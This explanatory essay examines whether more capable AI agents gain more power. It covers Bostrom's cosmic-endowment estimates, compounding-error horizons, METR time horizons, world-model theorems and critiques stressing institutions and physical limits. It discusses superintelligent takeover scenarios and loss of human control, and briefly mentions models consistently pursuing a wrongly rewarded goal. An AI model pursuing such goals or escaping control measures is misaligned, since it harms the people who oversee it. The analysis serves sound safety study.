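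The phrase "whatever it wants" is accurate for an agent that reaches the threshold, because an agent that cares about human happiness and one that cares about paperclips could launch the same probes at the same speed and decide what to do with the stars after the last probe arrived.

Much depends on the condition that there be no opposition. *Space races* cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that a species spreading through space would face economic and evolutionary pressure to use more and more of the resources it found for further settlement. Even a successful expansion could then leave relatively little for other purposes.

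### How much is out there

Bostrom's book also estimates the resources that such a singleton could use. The singleton's probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars if they travelled at half the speed of light, or about 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%, before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. These figures assume that nothing travels faster than light and that the expansion continues to accelerate.

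To convert stars into computation, Bostrom imagines surrounding each one with solar collectors that capture most of its output, about 10²⁶ watts for a star like the sun. He assumes very small mechanical computers operating near the known physical limit of energy efficiency, which would give each star about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. The rest is multiplication:

10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds of starlight = 10⁸⁵ operations

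He converts this total into human lives to show its size. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, a century of simulated life takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, and the total would be enough for about 10⁵⁸ such lives. The number of operations is more useful here than the number of lives, since an agent could use them to simulate lives, compute digits of pi or do anything else that a computer can do. Critics can also reasonably object to measuring the future in human lives when its inhabitants may be nothing like us.

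The inputs are very uncertain. Estimates of a single star's computing power differ by a factor of about 100,000. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counts only the 10¹³ or so stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, and assumes 10⁴² operations per second for each star. Yudkowsky's *Cosmic endowment* (2017) also uses roughly 10⁴² operations per second, but counts about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that computing takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilization that waited for the universe to cool could do up to about 10³⁰ times as much computing.

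Other civilizations could reduce the total. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes that there are none in the observable universe, and in 2003 he noted that this assumption becomes less certain as the region considered gets larger. A reader of *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, a page that reprints the estimate, suggests that expanding alien civilizations might leave humanity a much smaller share. Another reader answers, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something". Dividing a number this large by a thousand hardly matters, but humanity's share could be zero if a stronger civilization reached our galaxy first.

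These numbers measure how much matter and energy physics would allow an agent to reach, and so the size of the largest possible outcomes. They are not evidence that more capable agents achieve more. Bostrom looks to human history for evidence that intelligence brings an agent closer to that limit.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Bostrom begins his chapter on superpowers by claiming that humans dominate the Earth mainly because our brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. Chimpanzees are close relatives with smaller brains, and their survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests. Bostrom reasons that if such a small difference had such large effects, an intellect far beyond ours would plausibly be extremely powerful.

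*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had come before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to us to be like that of a human to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants are presumably far more intelligent than mice, but mice don't live at their mercy.

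Davis's objection makes it hard to treat the human case as one point on a smooth curve. If most of the growth in brain size changed little and the last part changed a great deal, then something about the last part mattered more than the amount of growth. It may have been a threshold that machines will also cross, or that today's machines already have. We can't learn from the history of one species whether there is another threshold above it.

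Culture is the most obvious explanation for why humans achieved so much more in the latest part of their history. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing and industry came later. For most of those 300,000 years, people with brains much like ours lived in small groups, without cities or metal tools, and had little effect on the wider world. One participant in the guide's discussion claims that humans of 20,000 years ago had capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, and attributes the rise since then to accumulated knowledge. Another asks why we should credit general intelligence at all, when our ability to store and pass on information would explain the same history.

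A third replies that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This is a good answer to the claim that early humans had almost no reach, since they had settled every continent except Antarctica before farming began. But they survived in cold places because they had fire, sewn clothing and stone tools, which they learned to make from one another. A clever person who grew up alone would be unlikely to invent all of these before the first winter.

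The two explanations are compatible. A change in the mind may have made culture possible, and culture may then have produced most of the growth in what humans could achieve. A participant in the discussion lists three candidates for that change from the research literature, which are handling symbols, processing nested structures, and sharing goals with others. If any of these is right, intelligence made larger achievements possible, but they came hundreds of thousands of years later.

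The objection also weakens claims about intelligence more than claims about capability. A modern engineer may have the same intelligence as a hunter of 50,000 years ago, but she can bring about far more outcomes and so is more capable. Culture is part of the reason, but it also makes her dependent on other people, since she can't build a bridge without the mines, factories and banks they run.

Defenders of Bostrom's comparison can reply that AI systems would not need to repeat the long human delay. A child takes years to learn what the adults around her already know. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers can copy a trained model as many times as their hardware allows. If one system learned to design better batteries, every later copy of it would start with that skill, whereas even a good human apprentice learns only part of what the master knows.

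This is a strong reply to the part of the objection about time, but it is weaker on how new knowledge arises. Copying a model spreads what it has already learned, but what one running copy discovers doesn't reach the others unless someone retrains the model on it or the copies keep shared notes. Human culture also drew on people who differed and often disagreed, while a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same mistake.

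An experiment could separate the effects of individual skill and shared learning. Researchers could give two groups of identical copies the same long project and the same computing power, but let only one group share discoveries among its members. If that group completed much more of the project, sharing would explain much of the difference, as the objection from culture implies. If both groups did equally well, and more capable models outperformed weaker ones with or without sharing, the evidence would favor Bostrom's emphasis on the individual mind.

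## What longer plans require, and how far AI systems get

However an agent learns to build a bridge, it still has to complete a long series of steps without ruining the result. Researchers can calculate how an agent's reliability limits how many steps it can complete, and they can test how far AI systems get.

### Compounding errors

Suppose that each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins everything. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its 50% horizon, the length of plan that it finishes half the time, is

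n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Putting 0.8 in place of 0.5 gives the length that it finishes four times out of five.

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Every extra nine in the first column makes the plan about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely shows on such a test, but it doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes another quarter of a percentage point. Gains in per-step accuracy can therefore keep shrinking while plan length grows exponentially.

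By the same formula, a plan of 690 steps has about one chance in a thousand of succeeding if each step has a 99% chance of success. Yet people finish projects with far more steps, though they surely make more than one mistake per hundred. They can do this because they notice and correct most of their mistakes.

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, and catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors without taking extra steps, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. Its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if it got 99.9% of steps right and repaired nothing. Repairing half of its errors would raise the horizon to 138 steps.

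Checking the work in blocks can help even more. Suppose the agent divides the 690-step plan into ten blocks of 69 steps, checks each block at the end, and restarts the block if anything is wrong. Each block takes two attempts on average, so the agent can expect to finish after about 1,380 steps, where before it had almost no chance of finishing.

Both calculations assume that the agent can recognize a mistake and undo it. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but sending a threatening letter or demolishing a wall can't be undone. Larger goals often involve more irreversible steps, so an agent that completes long programming tasks may be less reliable on equally long tasks in other fields.

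### Carrying out a plan

Real systems don't have a constant p. To see how reliability changes as a task goes on, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

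All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model in this experiment, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy started higher and fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

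Two possible causes were the growing length of the text the models had to process and the mistakes in it. The researchers separated the two by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. Inserting errors lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when a long history was correct, but they still did worse when it was full of mistakes.

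Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum. This is the opposite of repair, because each error makes the next one more likely.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could complete more than six additions in one turn at least 80% of the time. With it, the limit was 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

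Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the gap between them illustrates the formula. If accuracy per step were constant, 2,176 additions would require about 99.99% per step and 120 would require about 99.8%. Two systems whose longest tasks differ eighteenfold would then differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step.

Adding numbers is a poor proxy for running a business, and a pocket calculator would do it better than any of the models tested. The scoring also counts a run as a failure after one mistake, even if the model later corrects it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of why long plans fail than of how long a plan any system can carry out with ordinary tools.

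### What an agent has to know

An agent's reliability depends partly on how well it can predict the results of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a great deal about how its world works to be good at a wide range of goals that take many steps.

The agent's world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, such as a cleaning robot going to the kitchen, then the living room, then its charging station.

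**Goal depth** is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve one after another. If a goal can be met in more than one way, its depth is that of the longest alternative. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and the depth is that of whichever option has the longer sequence of sub-goals.

**Failure rate**, written δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 up to depth n, its probability of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least 90% of the highest probability any agent could reach. For a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time, this agent would need to succeed at least 45% of the time.

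Theorem 1 concerns any agent that has a failure rate of at most δ for all goals up to some depth n greater than 1. Let P be the true probability that a certain action, in a certain state, leads to a certain next state. Somebody who knows nothing about the world can estimate P just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it chooses. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

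If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent always achieves the best possible performance (δ = 0), the expression becomes √(0.5 ÷ (n − 1)). At depth 101 the error is at most 0.071, so the estimate lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. At depth 10,001 the error is at most 0.007. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 10,001 is at most 0.022.

The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The experimenter has the agent choose between two goals, which are to pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most r times, or to pull it 100 times and have the door open more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If r is very low, the agent should bet on more than r openings. As the experimenter raises r, a competent agent will eventually switch to the other bet, and a switch at around 30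 means that the door opens about 30% of the time. An agent that confused 30% with 50% would choose the wrong bet too often to keep its failure rate low.

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the next state either satisfies or doesn't. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we can't infer useful bounds on any of these probabilities from its choices. To press the better of two buttons, it only has to know which one is more likely to work, not whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. An agent needs accurate knowledge of the probabilities only when it has to combine several steps.

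These theorems support the ability reading in one respect. The knowledge of the world that an agent needs for one set of long goals could also serve quite different goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can be used to find a good plan for any well-defined objective. They also conclude that such an agent's range can't exceed what it can learn about a complicated and unpredictable world.

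The theorems don't support the claim that more capable agents are motivated to pursue larger goals. The experimenter gives the agent every goal as an input, like the current state, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent would do without one. Whether training on long tasks also produces large goals is a separate question.

The converse of Theorem 1 does not hold, because an agent with an accurate model may still fail at its goals. It may know exactly how every chess piece moves and still play badly because it plans badly. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses its model. It shows only that someone else could extract that information from the agent's choices.

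Most real agents would not meet the theorem's conditions, because they do well at some long goals and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

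### Extensions from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose some of its actions at random, and it need not see exactly which state it is in, but its failure rate must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that if the agent doesn't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities. The original proof used goals with an enormous number of alternatives.

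The result for hidden states has an odd consequence when every state looks the same. The agent then needs to know hardly anything except the odds for its first choice. It can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing a bet and then wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might be false if the agent also had to hurry, as almost any real agent does.

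In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could satisfy the original condition at great depth. They consider agents that respond only to the current state and goal, without memory or randomness. They prove that if such an agent is even slightly imperfect, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it fails more often. Similarly, when p is below 1, pⁿ approaches 0 as n grows.

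One proposed method tests an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For an agent that makes no errors on the relevant goals up to depth 101, it estimates a transition's probability to within about 0.005, compared with 0.071 from Theorem 1. A long plan may depend heavily on a few transitions. An agent that buys things online, for instance, can misunderstand most of a website without harm, but it has to understand the checkout page.

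### METR's time horizons

The research organization METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes its original method. METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured how long people take to complete them. It then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, because the horizon measures how long the task takes people.

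In METR's first results, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. Horizons have grown faster since then. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of only 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. The horizons for 50% and 80% success were both doubling every 212 or 213 days. On that trend, leading models would take about 14 months to reach 80% reliability on tasks they could already do half the time.

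The tasks also leave out much of what makes large projects difficult. All of them could be scored automatically, which suits how developers train these models. The agents had generous resources and didn't have to deal with other agents. The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and computers can instantly do arithmetic that would take a person years. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is good evidence about long, self-contained technical work but much weaker evidence about running a shop or negotiating a treaty.

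### The half-life model

An AI that can do an eight-hour task can have trouble with a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just one eight-hour task after another. Ord explains this with the compounding calculation, using minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called its half-life. An agent with an eight-hour half-life will complete an eight-hour task half the time and a 16-hour task a quarter of the time.

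This model predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fits the prediction, with a ratio of 3.9 between its 50% and 80% horizons, but Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't. On the original suite, METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. A constant risk would have given an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply for an agent that does so well at long ones.

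One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the instructions, and be fairly safe afterwards. Ord had earlier hypothesized that AI agents have a constant rate of failure. In 2026 he came to favor a falling rate instead, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably isn't constant.

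The same curve can appear without any change in risk during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on the half of tasks that suit it and ten minutes on the half that don't. Its risk of failure is constant within each task, but across all tasks its 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of about six. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a risk that rises during each task, however precisely METR measures them.

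Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls as the agent goes on, the single two-hour attempt is more likely to succeed, because its second hour is safer than its first. If the risk rises, succeeding at both one-hour attempts is more likely.

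Zhao applied this test to METR's published records of tens of thousands of runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five most capable models on the original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. On METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When limited to tasks that METR had timed people doing, the test gave no clear result for any of the leading models.

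This analysis depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that long tasks don't vary more in difficulty than short ones. Other researchers will also want to check it, because it has a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a task, as they did in the word-and-number experiment, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Telling these apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

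Zhao also reports Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's finding that when METR ran an agent several times on one task, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. About 60% would have if the attempts had been independent. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore succeeds almost always at some five-hour tasks and hardly ever at others, rather than having an even chance at each.

This matters for large goals because they combine many different kinds of work. If a plan requires a kind of step that the agent rarely gets right, the plan will probably fail, however good the agent is at the rest. The agent then needs a new skill, a different route to the goal, or someone else who can do that step.

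### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail consistently or erratically. An agent running a shop fails consistently if it always orders oat milk instead of cow's milk, and erratically if it orders oat milk one day, paint the next and nothing the day after. The difference matters to anybody worried about AI systems with the wrong goals, because an agent that keeps failing erratically can't carry out a long plan for a bad end.

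Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference. They gave a model the same question many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers then calculated what they call error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

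Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes steadier. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a new one has 1 for both. Total error falls from 10 to 2 and variance halves, but error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

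In every setting, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the mistakes in the longer half were markedly less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, made its errors slightly more consistent in most cases, perhaps because it had more chances to correct itself.

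Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

A simpler experiment gives a possible explanation. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

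Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They suggest averaging several answers as a partial remedy. When they did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is rarely practical for actions in the world, since an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

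The measurements only partly support the conclusion, because inconsistent answers are evidence that an agent lacks ability, and only sometimes evidence that it lacks a stable goal. A burglar who doesn't know the combination of a safe tries a different number each time. His guesses would score as highly incoherent, although his goal never changes. A model that gives five different answers to a difficult physics question may likewise be pursuing one goal, the right answer, without being able to reach it.

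The method also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's, so it can't detect what goal a model pursues when nobody has given it one. For open-ended questions about AI behavior, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. None of the tasks lasted for weeks or offered the models anything worth acquiring.

The researchers point to an important exception. They believe that training had rewarded these models for roughly the right thing on these tasks. If developers instead reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may learn to pursue it with less and less variance. Almost all of the remaining error would then be bias, so the model would fail in the same direction every time.

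## Limits that more capability does not remove

An agent that never makes a mistake still needs time, materials and other people's cooperation. Some critics of the ability reading think these matter more than intelligence, so other limits would soon hold back an agent that gained only in intelligence.

### The Stalin objection

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. By the same definition, Joseph Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin held the power of life and death over everyone across 11 time zones, according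 to the introduction to *Stephen Kotkin*, the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Stalin's biographer.

Patel also considers defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. That definition would exclude Stalin, but it would also mean that intelligence has little to do with power, since physicists don't run the world. Patel suspects that this kind of intelligence correlates with extreme power even less than height does, though he gives no figures. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate.

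Stalin's career shows why power is a poor measure of capability. In 1916 he was an exile in Siberia, and by 1930 he ruled the Soviet Union. His abilities can't have grown nearly as much as his power did, so most of the increase must have come from the revolution, the Communist Party and his position in it. But he also outmaneuvered rivals in the same party. Skill at winning allies and removing opponents is a capability too, even if intelligence tests don't measure it.

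Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But he claims that developers mostly train AI systems for economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at those tasks isn't strongly correlated with power.

Patel also thinks that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with how well nations do. The national comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

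Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Those firms could still achieve enormous things, so he disagrees with Bostrom more about how AI systems would become powerful than about whether they could. The two routes may also be fairly similar. One of Patel's readers argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that Amazon outcompetes other retailers because, as an organization, it thinks very hard about supply chains, stock and land.

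### Test scores and high office

If intelligence were the main source of power, the people who run large organizations should have exceptional test scores. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman test this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), using data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

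| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
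| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If the scores follow a normal curve, the average head of a large company scored higher than about 80% of men and the average doctor higher than about 88%, though the executive earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The army's scale couldn't have shown this, because its highest score is only two standard deviations above average. Still, an average of 6.7 is well short of 9, so large companies evidently don't choose their leaders mainly by test score. The table also gives some support to the ability reading, because chief executives' average score rises with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Intelligence may help people run larger organizations, or a good education may improve both their scores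 and their careers.

Another of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a great deal for gaining power. The most powerful people still aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter.

All these figures come from comparing people, who differ much less from one another than a future machine might differ from any of them. Suppose every player in a basketball league is between 195 and 205 centimeters tall. Height would be a poor predictor of scoring in that league, but a player three meters tall would probably still dominate it. For this reason, one reader thinks it is better to compare people with lions. The Swedish scores are therefore evidence against the idea that a slightly more intelligent agent would be much more powerful, but they are little evidence about a vastly more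 intelligent one.

### Waiting for the physical world

Some parts of a project don't go faster when people think faster. Concrete takes the same time to set no matter who designed the building. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and the rest is steps like this, making thinking instant leaves 1 − f of the original time, so the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast if thinking took half the time, and ten times as fast if it took 90%.

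If thought takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the project runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on thought | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 100 times as fast | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, making it ten times faster achieves most of the possible time savings, and another tenfold increase saves little more. Two agents could therefore differ greatly in how fast they think and still finish such a project at almost the same time.

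Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), approaches the problem as an economist would. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence, which is how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page based on his essay, summarizes the five limiting factors he identifies:

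- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody can generate instantly.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist, or the work may require their involvement.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

The formula makes delays look more rigid than they are, because it assumes the list of slow steps stays the same. Suppose chemists have ten promising compounds, each takes a year to test, and only the tenth works. Testing them in order takes ten years. A better chemist can't shorten a trial, but she might choose the right compound on her second attempt and finish in two years. With enough money and patients, an average chemist could test all ten at once and finish in one year.

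Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other factors over time, though never completely. He notes that the most important advances in biotechnology come from a few general tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. These tools make many later experiments quicker or unnecessary.

Some readers of Amodei's essay on the online forum LessWrong think he still overestimates the bottlenecks. One doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI systems might put far more intellectual work into a subject than our whole civilization has. Another guesses that humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as people. Amodei answers that AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit its effects. Neither side has measured how much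 of the waiting in science is avoidable. The amount surely varies by field, since a mathematician waits for very little while someone studying human aging may wait decades.

Slow steps mostly delay large outcomes without making them smaller. An agent that has to wait five years for a trial can still cure the disease. But a delay limits what the agent can achieve if there is a deadline, for example because a rival will finish first or the agent's owner will replace it within a year. A fixed supply also limits what an agent can achieve. If nobody can build more planes, hiring brilliant pilots can strengthen an air force only up to a point.

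### Unpredictable systems

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error is 1,000 times its original size. The forecast then lasts about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Making the instruments 1,000 times as precise adds only about 20 days to the forecast, and making them a million times as precise adds only about 40.

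Barak and Edelman argue that companies and countries are unpredictable in a similar way, although they don't claim that either meets the formal definition of chaos. Over short periods, a sophisticated forecast of the weather or the economy can easily beat a simple one. The advantage shrinks as the period gets longer, until no forecast beats a basic rule of thumb. They conclude that superior intelligence would help an AI much more with engineering than with long-term strategy.

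Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, which the managers can then check. An AI chief executive might have a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only if one considers a huge number of later moves, so the firm would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think real markets are too unpredictable for such plans to work, so the fully automated firm would have little or no advantage. The fair comparison for a superintelligence is therefore with people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

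Readers of the essay raise two good objections. They argue that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most elaborate plans fail isn't enough. They also dispute that scientists and engineers have short-term goals while executives and politicians have long-term ones. Mathematicians may spend decades on a research program, while many executives worry mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If that is right, the Swedish scores are weak evidence on whether intelligence helps with long-term planning, because the highest-paid jobs in the table may not require much long-term planning.

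The essay also argues that compounding errors make it hard to train an AI for long-term planning, since the AI would rarely reach a reward that comes only after many actions. This worry was reasonable in 2022, but time horizons on technical tasks have since grown much faster than it would suggest.

A more general reply is that an agent can reach a distant goal without predicting the whole route. A ship that sets out one degree off course for a port 1,000 kilometers away will miss it by about 17 kilometers. A navigator who checks the ship's position every 10 kilometers will find it less than 200 meters off its line at the first check and can correct the heading. The founder of a chain of shops doesn't need to know which branches will be losing money in ten years, because she can close them when they do.

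AI systems might also be unusually good at steering by feedback. A system that reads every sale as it happens can react to a problem before a board that meets four times a year has heard of it. But human managers with good software could see the same sales figures, so the system's advantage would come from reacting faster and in more places at once.

Feedback helps an agent only if errors show up while it can still correct them. The effects of a climate policy may take decades to appear, and nobody can undo a nuclear war. So although unpredictability limits how far ahead any agent can see, it prevents large outcomes only where the agent has to get something right the first time.

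### Authority and institutions

An agent that knows exactly what to do may still need someone's permission to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base much of their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) on this point. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that power, rather than intelligence, determines AI's effects on the world. Like those who credit human dominance to culture, they attribute humanity's power to its knowledge and tools.

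Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the worry about superintelligence as a fear that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will lose control as a result. People with this worry usually doubt that anyone can keep a highly capable system from becoming powerful, so they focus on giving it good values. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting its power is more promising. For example, an organization can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cutoffs. New rules introduced such cutoffs in the stock market after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

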